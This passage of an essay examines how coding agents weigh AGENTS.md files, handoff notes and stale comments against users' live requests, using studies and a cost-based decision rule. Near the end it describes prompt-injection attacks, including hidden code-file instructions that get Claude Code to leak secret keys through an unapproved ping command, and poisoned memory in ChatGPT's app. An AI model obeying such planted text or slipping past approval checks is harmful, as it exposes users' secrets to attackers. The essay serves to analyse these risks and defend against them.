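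Some of that apparent obedience is coincidence, since a model told to write clear function names would probably have done so anyway. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave a separate score for the rules that go against what models do without them. Every model did worse on these, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A language model judged most of the results, and when a second model judged a sample of them, the two agreed on only 62.1% of verdicts, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

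### The file against the user's request

A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues tested direct conflicts using four pairs of incompatible style rules. They put the two rules of each pair in different places, then swapped them. Across nine older models, 889 of 916 runs had a clear winner.

System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for first place, ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. The estimates were 0.65 for project files and 0.60 for user instructions, which means a project file would beat the user's instruction about 51% of the time.

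The AGENTS.md format puts the user's prompt above the file, so a tie between them is a poor result. But the experiment covers only four style conflicts, and real users often make an exception explicit, as in "no tests this time". An agent may handle that better than a preference that contradicts the file without being stated as an exception.

The result also pools the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show which of them tend to side with the user. Only six of the nine individually matched the overall order of the five places. None of the other studies discussed here tested a live request against an instruction file.

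Xu and Wu's sentence, a standing instruction from the user, comes closest to a comparison by agent. Both Claude Code and Codex followed it over the project's file in most choices. Codex normally favours the project's file over the user's, so it probably followed the sentence because it addressed the conflict directly. This suggests that a user who writes "ignore what AGENTS.md says about number formats" has a better chance of being obeyed than one who only states a preference. Researchers could test this by making the same request with and without a mention of the file.

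### Files that agents write and files that developers write

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, compared instruction files generated by agents with those committed by developers. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction files and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed one. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a file and with a file the agent had generated using its vendor's recommended command. In the lesser-known projects, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

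Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on average in the popular projects and 2% in the others. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between generated and developers' files was (p = 0.038). The size of that difference is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 7%, while the averages in its results suggest something closer to 4%.

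Generated files raised the cost of the work by 20% in the popular projects and 23% in the others, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more of the project. For example, they used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for now, and to limit the files they write themselves to requirements that the project doesn't already make clear. This fits the finding that overviews of the codebase didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Almost all the files that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generated contained such an overview. Using a stronger model to write the file didn't help consistently either.

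The study doesn't show that agents trust developers more, because the two kinds of file had different contents and the experiment didn't vary what the agent knew about who wrote them. The label "developer-written" is also approximate. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded from the clear differences between committed and generated files that people probably wrote or edited the committed ones. In Zarzycki's census, about a third of instruction sets show a trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or a first commit by an agent.

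A later and smaller study also found no clear effect on success. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had either no guidance, the project's AGENTS.md always in context, or reference pages they could open when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without guidance and 55.6% with either kind of guidance. Codex succeeded in 58.8% of runs without guidance, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the reference pages.

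This supports the finding that instruction files make no large difference, but it can't confirm the small advantage of developers' files. Khatri estimates that with 17 tasks the study would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had mostly failed at the programming itself, for instance by choosing the wrong design, and no fact in an instruction file would have helped.

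Khatri also discusses work by Lulla and others, who reported that AGENTS.md files reduce running time and output. Khatri suggests that studies of a single agent disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or impossible for another. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit the ETH study well, because that study tested Codex and Qwen Code as well as the Claude-family agents Khatri describes.

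One of Khatri's smaller findings is relevant to lines like B, the warning about the retry limit. In one project, AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it only after looking for an explanation of the timings. Still, a warning about something the code doesn't reveal plausibly helps more than a description of what the code already shows.

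All these success rates measure only whether tests pass. An agent could pass every test while using the wrong logging library, or after deleting a table that no test uses, so the studies can't show whether instruction files help agents avoid such mistakes.

### An experiment on authorship

None of the studies discussed here tests whether agents respond differently when only the stated author of a line changes. McMillan cites earlier work that gives some reason to expect they would, because the models in it responded more to signs of authority and expertise than to the formal rank of a message.

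Xu and Wu's projects would be a good starting point. Researchers could keep the text and its place in the file the same and add one of four labels.

| Label | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No author given | The baseline |
| Written by an earlier agent | Whether agents discount text from other agents |
| Written by the maintainer | Whether they defer more to a person in charge |
| Written by an earlier agent, approved by the maintainer | Whether approval makes up for the author |

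With 40 projects, two agents and two runs for each label, this would take 640 runs, twice as many as in Xu and Wu's study. A fifth label of similar length that gives no information about the author, for example one that repeats the file's name, would show whether adding any words at all has an effect. The labels would have to be in ordinary text, because Claude Code removes some comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives it.

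Some of the lines should be true and others stale. If every line were false, an agent that ignored everything other agents wrote would get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore useful warnings such as line B. The experiment should also cover rules, warnings, tasks and reported permissions, because who wrote the line matters differently for each. For line A, a careful agent would check the database whatever the label said. For line C, the order to drop a table, the maintainer's approval could reasonably change what the agent does, at least if the user had asked it to work through the task file.

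Researchers would need to record whether the agent looked for evidence, what it then did and whether it told the user. Recording only whether it followed the line would not be enough, because an agent that opens the database definition before choosing a number format has responded sensibly to a doubtful source, even if it ends up agreeing with that source.

Anyone can type "Written by the maintainer", so in some runs the git history should contradict the label, for instance by showing that an agent's commit added both the line and the label. An agent that is more likely to follow the line because of the label, without checking the history, would be easy to mislead.

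## Weighing the text against a live instruction

The experiments on outdated files measured only what agents do. How a careful agent should act depends partly on what the user has just asked for. The user may have settled the question a line is about, contradicted the line, not mentioned the matter, or left it unclear whether they had the line in mind.

| Situation | Example request | What should prevail |
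|---|---|---|
| Settled | Drop invoices_old, the auditors have their copy. | The request |
| Conflict | Raise the retry limit to 5. | The request if the user has the right to decide, after a warning if the line reports something they may not know |
| Silence | Add a refund endpoint. | The project's rules on how to do the work, but no line that adds to the work or to the agent's powers |
| Ambiguity | Finish the invoice clean-up. | The reading that is easiest to undo, until the user answers |

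### Requests that settle the matter or conflict with a line

Line C in the task file is an order to drop invoices_old. Once the user gives the same order and addresses the main reason against it, the agent no longer needs to know who wrote line C. It should still take the usual care with a deletion, such as confirming that it is connected to the right database.

A user's instruction to "raise the retry limit to 5" conflicts with line B, the comment warning that the payment provider blocks the company above 3 retries. The user has the right to set the limit but may not know that this change could cut off the company's payments, so the agent should mention the comment and ask before raising the limit. If the user replies that the provider has lifted the restriction, the agent can make the change. If an instruction conflicts only with an old note about keeping functions short, the agent can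 follow it without asking.

The choice is harder when the user contradicts a rule the repository owner has adopted. Suppose the team reviewed and merged "Every change needs a test", and the user says "no tests this time". The AGENTS.md format gives the user's prompt priority. But under Anthropic's rules for a similar conflict, between the operator who built a product and the person using it, Claude should generally side with the operator, unless this would mean harming or deceiving the user, or keeping them from help they urgently need.

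A repository owner resembles an operator because both set standing rules and are usually absent when the user makes a request. But operators agree to Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for how their product uses Claude, and a repository owner has made no such commitments. If the user is an outsider who downloaded the project, the owner isn't a principal.

I think the agent can follow a live instruction over the text as long as the owner can still reject the change. The user can decide what the agent does in their own working copy, and the owner can decide what to merge. So the agent can leave out the test and say so in the pull request. It shouldn't add an empty test to get past the automated check, because that would take the decision away from the owner.

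If the rule is "Never run migrations against the production database", a reviewer can't undo the damage from breaking it. The agent should ask whether the user has the right to make an exception, and leave the database alone until it gets an answer. If the user says they run the database, the agent can usually accept this. Anthropic points out that people who give false context to get help take on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

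Some conflicts disappear once the agent considers what the rule was for. In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator tells Claude to use only formal English and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted formality and not thought about other languages, so Claude might answer formally in both English and French. Similarly, the invoicing company could have a rule that every endpoint requires a login, and the user could ask for an endpoint that receives refund confirmations from the payment provider, whose server can't log in. The rule probably exists to keep strangers out, and checking the provider's signature would do that. The agent can build the endpoint with that check and explain why.

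### Silent and ambiguous requests

Most requests don't mention most of the text an agent finds in a repository. OpenAI expects its models to fill in details that a request leaves out, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic describes "background desiderata", standards that users hold but might not think to state, such as not switching to another programming language. Most project conventions are standards of this kind, so an agent has reason to follow them when the user doesn't mention them.

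But the user's silence is not a reason to take on extra work. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about other bugs, but doesn't necessarily want Claude to fix them. Likewise, the agent can mention line C, the old instruction to drop a table, without dropping the table.

The instruction "Finish the invoice clean-up" is ambiguous, but the task file can help the agent interpret it, even if nobody ever approved the file. If the file is headed "Invoice clean-up" and half its items are done, the user probably means the remaining items, including line C.

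When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI tells its models to minimise the irreversible harm they expect from a misunderstanding. So the agent can do the other items first and ask about the table at the end, when the user will already be reviewing the work. Anthropic counts unnecessary questions on simple tasks as a fault, so the agent shouldn't ask about every item.

### A decision rule

If the request doesn't settle whether to follow a line, the agent can compare the mistake of following a line that no principal would endorse with the mistake of ignoring a line that a principal would endorse. Let p be the probability that a principal with the right to decide would endorse the line now, for this task, if they knew what the agent knows.

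- The expected loss from following the line is (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly following it.
- The expected loss from ignoring the line is p × the cost of wrongly ignoring it.

The agent should follow the line, ignore it, or ask a question, whichever leads to the smallest loss. Ignoring a line means doing what the agent would have done without it. For line A, "Store amounts as floating-point numbers", that means matching the existing code.

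F is the harm from wrongly following a line, I is the harm from wrongly ignoring it, and p is the probability that a principal would endorse it. If the agent cannot ask, following is better when p is greater than F / (F + I). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should follow any line that a principal would more likely than not endorse. If wrongly following is nine times as harmful, p has to be above 0.9.

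The agent also shouldn't ask a question if at least one of the two mistakes would do less harm than asking. Whatever p is, the smaller of the two expected losses is at most F × I / (F + I), which is less than the loss from the less harmful mistake.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule for the refund endpoint. All costs are in euros. Asking the user a question costs 10, because the user needs a few minutes to stop, read it and answer.

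| Line | p | Cost of wrongly following | Cost of wrongly ignoring | Expected loss if followed | Expected loss if ignored | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before checking the database | 0.7 | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 140 | Check, or else ask |
| A, after checking | 0.02 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,960 | 4 | Ignore |
| B: retry limit | 0.6 | 20 | 20,000 | 8 | 12,000 | Follow |
| C: drop the table | 0.05 | 50,000 | 5 | 47,500 | 0.25 | Ignore |
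| D: skip the tests | 0.2 | 500 | 1 | 400 | 0.20 | Ignore and run the tests |

If the agent wrongly follows line A, the wrong refunds go out until somebody notices and corrects them. If it wrongly ignores the line even though the team has just decided to use floating-point, somebody has to rewrite the refund code. The agent starts with p at 0.7 because most lines in a committed AGENTS.md are probably still good. At 0.7, asking a question is less trouble than either mistake, but looking at the database definition is less trouble still, and it lowers p to 0.02.

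For line B, resending a few refunds until somebody reads the agent's report and raises the limit costs 20 euros, and half a day without payments costs 20,000 euros.

For line C, 50,000 is the cost of losing invoice records the company may have to keep, and 5 is the cost of storing an unused table a little longer. With these costs, dropping the table is better only if p is above 0.9999.

If the agent wrongly follows line D, we assume a one in ten chance that the untested refund code has a fault, which would cost 5,000. Running the tests unnecessarily wastes about ten minutes of machine time.

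### How the answer changes

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Expected loss if followed | Expected loss if ignored | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the comment is three years old, so p falls to 0.4 | 12 | 8,000 | Ask |
| C: the user has asked the agent to work through the task file, so p rises to 0.9 and leaving the job undone costs 30 | 5,000 | 27 | Ask |
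| C: the same request, but with a tested backup, so wrongly dropping the table costs 50 | 5 | 27 | Follow |
| D: the tests take three hours and a customer is waiting, so running them needlessly costs 200 | 400 | 40 | Ask |

The two rows for line C have the same request and the same p, but the backup changes the answer from asking to dropping the table. Making an action reversible often takes an agent less effort than finding out what somebody wanted. OpenAI recommends backing up the current state and doing a trial run before an irreversible step. The agent could also rename the table, wait to see whether anything breaks, and leave the deletion to a person.

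For line B, the answer barely depends on p. If the agent couldn't ask, it should keep the limit at 3 even if it thought the warning had only a 1% chance of still holding. This is a numerical example of the earlier asymmetry between restrictions and permissions.

The rule does not let the agent go beyond what the user has allowed, however high p is. If a line calls for a step outside those limits, the agent can only ignore the line or ask. Under OpenAI's rules on scope, this holds even if the step seems to be in the user's interest. In the last row for line C, the agent may drop the table because the user told it to work through the file. If the user had only asked for a refund endpoint, the agent could not drop the table without asking, even though the backup would make the deletion less harmful.

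The agent should also consider losses to people outside the conversation. A user in a hurry may think skipping the tests is worth the risk, but customers bear part of that risk because the refund code could pay the wrong person.

Estimating p is the weakest part of the method. Anthropic suggests that Claude judge an unclear request by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, and a similar exercise can help here. An agent that finds line D could imagine 1,000 repositories with a handoff note like it and estimate how many of the approvals would cover the change it is making now. Most approvals of this sort concern one particular change, so the number is probably small. This corrects for the tendency to judge a note only by how plausible it sounds. None of the experiments discussed earlier measured how well agents make such estimates,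 so the rule is most useful when the two costs differ enough that a rough guess will do.

### Should agents distrust everything or follow the files?

Some security specialists would object to an agent estimating how far to trust a repository, because they think it shouldn't trust it at all. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to treat all repository content, including issues, comments and READMEs, as untrusted input when an agent processes it. It gives the same advice for text that one agent passes to another, even if both belong to the same developer.

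The best argument for this is that the agent can't tell who wrote the text it reads. An attacker who can post an issue or edit a README can reach an agent that may have all the developer's permissions and no one confirming its actions. The model receives the attacker's text and the team's in a single stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that determined attackers have consistently got around attempts to separate instructions from data, even when explicit markers divide the two. If nobody can make a model separate them reliably, it seems safer not to depend on the model to do so.

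This position handles lines A, C and D well. An agent that distrusts the repository checks the database before storing a refund, leaves the table alone and runs the tests. But it has trouble with line B. If "untrusted" means the agent should ignore the text, the agent raises the retry limit when refunds time out, and the provider blocks the company.

Programmers usually use "untrusted" in a milder sense, meaning that a program should check the input before using it. But the agent can't fully check line B from the repository. A program rejects web form input that it can't validate. An agent that treated a warning the same way would discard it for lack of proof, even though heeding it takes almost no effort.

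OWASP doesn't discuss what a project loses when its agents disregard earlier notes. But it tells teams to review changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to their build pipeline, which assumes that teams will keep using these files. Such strict review only makes sense if agents then follow the reviewed files.

The opposite position is that an agent should treat project files as standing instructions. OpenAI comes close to this with its rule that a request for a feature normally includes following the project's AGENTS and README files. Anthropic's advice on operators offers a good argument for it. An airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather with customers, without giving a reason. A new employee given the same instruction would assume it had a reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays, and would comply.

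A team that writes "use our own date library" shouldn't have to defend the choice in every session. An agent that reconsidered each rule would be slower and might follow a rule in one session but not the next. Consistent behavior also helps the team improve the file, since they can only tell that a rule is bad if agents follow it.

However, this position does badly on the four lines. The agent keeps the retry limit at 3, but it also sends the customer 20 cents, skips the tests and treats line C as an outstanding order to delete a table. OpenAI's four-way test would stop the agent at lines C and D, but probably not at line A. Anthropic also limits the comparison with a new employee by giving operators less benefit of the doubt the more harm their instructions could do. And the employee knows that the airline issued the instruction, whereas line D may not come from any person's instruction.

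Distrust is right on three of the four lines and obedience on one, but I made up these lines to be difficult. Most lines in an ordinary instruction file are probably closer to "use our own date library", and an agent should follow those without much thought. The decision rule favours distrust when wrongly following a line would have serious consequences, and obedience when wrongly ignoring it would.

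### Too many questions

If agents ask whenever they are unsure, users may start approving without reading. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on Cloudflare's blog, that requiring a person to approve every step leads to fatigue and "reflexive clicking". OpenAI gives the same reason for not scoping an agent's work too narrowly. Neither cites a measurement, but the way people click through cookie notices makes the claim plausible.

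If each needless question makes the user a little less careful with the next one, the cost of a question should include that effect and be higher than the listed 10 euros, perhaps 30. At 30 euros, the agent should never ask about line B, because wrongly heeding the warning costs only 20. When the user has told it to work through the task file, it should also leave the table in place without asking and say so in its report.

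The agent can also take up less of the user's time by looking for answers in the code first, as with line A, and saving any remaining questions for a single message at the end. None of the four lines in the first table needs a question once the agent has looked at the database.

### Repeating old mistakes

A different objection is that distrusting earlier notes wastes what earlier agents learned. Suppose one agent spent two hours finding out that the payment provider's test system rejects refunds below one euro, and wrote this down. If every later agent ignores the note, each may spend another two hours finding this out again.

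The agent should count this as a downside of wrongly ignoring the note. In this case, wrongly following the note would do little harm, because the only result would be a test with a larger refund. The agent should therefore use the note as evidence even if nobody approved it.

But a wrong line also does repeated damage. If AGENTS.md contains line A, every agent that works on payments could make the same mistake. So an agent that finds a bad line should report or correct it instead of just working around it. Xu and Wu's one-sentence instruction was useful partly because it led agents to report the conflicts they found.

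### Manipulated estimates

Silverlock accepts that an agent's inferences about what someone intended can inform a judgement of risk, but raises the most serious objection, which is that an attacker can shape those inferences, and so the agent's estimate, through the same text. For example, adding "Marek confirmed this on 3 October" to a line would raise p, and adding "the tests charge real cards" would raise the apparent cost of running them.

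The agent can partly protect itself by basing p on evidence the line's author couldn't easily have changed, such as the database definition, a review on the hosting site or the user's answer. This doesn't help if the agent is persuaded not to check that evidence. Silverlock argues that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary," and concludes that people can use a prompt to express what they want but not to enforce it.

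*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise recommends treating the model as untrusted. An authorised person sets the policy, software outside the model checks each action against it, and nothing the agent reads can widen its permissions. In the invoicing company, this could mean giving the agent a database account that can't delete tables, so that Line C would be harmless even if the agent misjudged it.

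The same paper describes an attack that shows why text saved for later sessions needs this protection. A malicious document or website could get ChatGPT's Mac app to store instructions in its memory that made it keep sending the user's later conversations to the attacker. Silverlock proposes checking an agent's inputs, including restored memory, before giving it any credentials or tools. If the inputs are unknown or unclassified, the agent starts with fewer capabilities or doesn't start. Under that policy, an agent that begins by loading an unreviewed handoff note could still read and edit code, but might not be able to reach the production database.

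Controls outside the model can have gaps too. In another attack in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a code file contained hidden instructions for Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which normally tests a connection, so the attacker could put the secrets into the address that `ping` looked up.

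These controls also can't replace the agent's judgement about every line. A database account can prevent the deletion in line C, and a required test run before merging can undo most of the harm from line D. The company could also cap retries in the payment code's configuration and require a person to approve any change to the cap. But no permission system would catch line A, because the agent is supposed to write amounts into the amounts column. Only a good test or an agent that compares the line with the database would prevent the 20-cent refund.

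### What to write for the next agent

Much of this weighing is necessary only because the earlier agents left out what they knew. An agent that writes a line for its successors should record whichever of these details bear on it:

- Who asked for it, or that nobody did.
- When the agent wrote it, so that a successor can compare it with later changes to the code.
- The evidence, preferably in a form the successor can check again.
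- The scope, such as the change, file or environment it applies to.
- When it expires, or when somebody should check it again.
- A link to the approval, if there was one.

Most comments need no more than two of these, and many need none. If an agent recorded all six for a comment about rounding, it would waste space in every later context window. The full list is for lines in which an agent asks a successor to do something, avoid something or rely on somebody's approval.

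A permission should expire at a definite point, such as when the change it was for is merged. A warning should have a review date, but stay in place until somebody reviews it.

The lines in the invoicing service could have looked like this. The details are again invented.

| Line | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| A | Store amounts as floating-point numbers. | In November 2025 the amounts column was floating-point. An agent read this from db/schema.sql. Check there before writing amounts. |
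| B | Do not raise the retry limit above 3, the payment provider blocks us. | Keep the retry limit at 3 or below. In February 2026 the provider blocked our account after a fourth attempt (pull request 212). Check the provider's current limits before changing this, or after February 2027. |
| C | Next, drop the table invoices_old. | Not approved: could we drop invoices_old? A search on 3 June 2026 found no code that reads it. Marek asked for a list of possible next steps but hasn't decided on this one. Ask him whether the auditors need it. |
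| D | The user approved skipping the tests here. | On 4 March 2026 Marek wrote "fine, skip them for this one" about the rounding fix (link to his comment). This ended when the fix was merged. Nobody has run the integration tests on the rounding code since. |

The rewritten line A shows the next agent where to look and is clearly a description of the code, not a rule. Leaving line A out would have been better still. Line B now includes a date and an incident that the next agent can look up, which should raise that agent's estimate of p well above 0.6.

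Line C is now a question instead of an order, because nobody had given the order. A successor told to work through the file now knows to ask Marek first. The rewritten line D clearly doesn't cover the refund endpoint, so there is nothing to estimate. It also records that the rounding code is still untested and could affect refunds, which is more useful than the permission.

An attacker can fake these details, so the successor should open the link to the approval. If the link is broken, the successor should treat the approval as missing.

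Notes also can't replace a log kept by the harness. Silverlock wants that log to record who started the task, which agent acted, what it did to which resource and what the result was, without depending on the model's account. A handoff note can add what the log wouldn't contain, such as why the agent chose its approach. OpenAI also recommends that models document what they did and how to reverse it. If an agent renamed a table, for example, its note should give the old name and the command that restores it.

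OWASP advises against letting an agent modify its own instruction files without explicit developer approval. An agent that has learned something worth adding to AGENTS.md should therefore propose the exact wording to the user, and put anything less important in a comment or in notes that agents don't load automatically.

If the agent adding the refund endpoint finds that line A is out of date, it should suggest removing the line, ideally in a separate commit so that a reviewer doesn't overlook the change among the refund code. Otherwise the next agent to work on payments will have to check the database again, and it may not think to.
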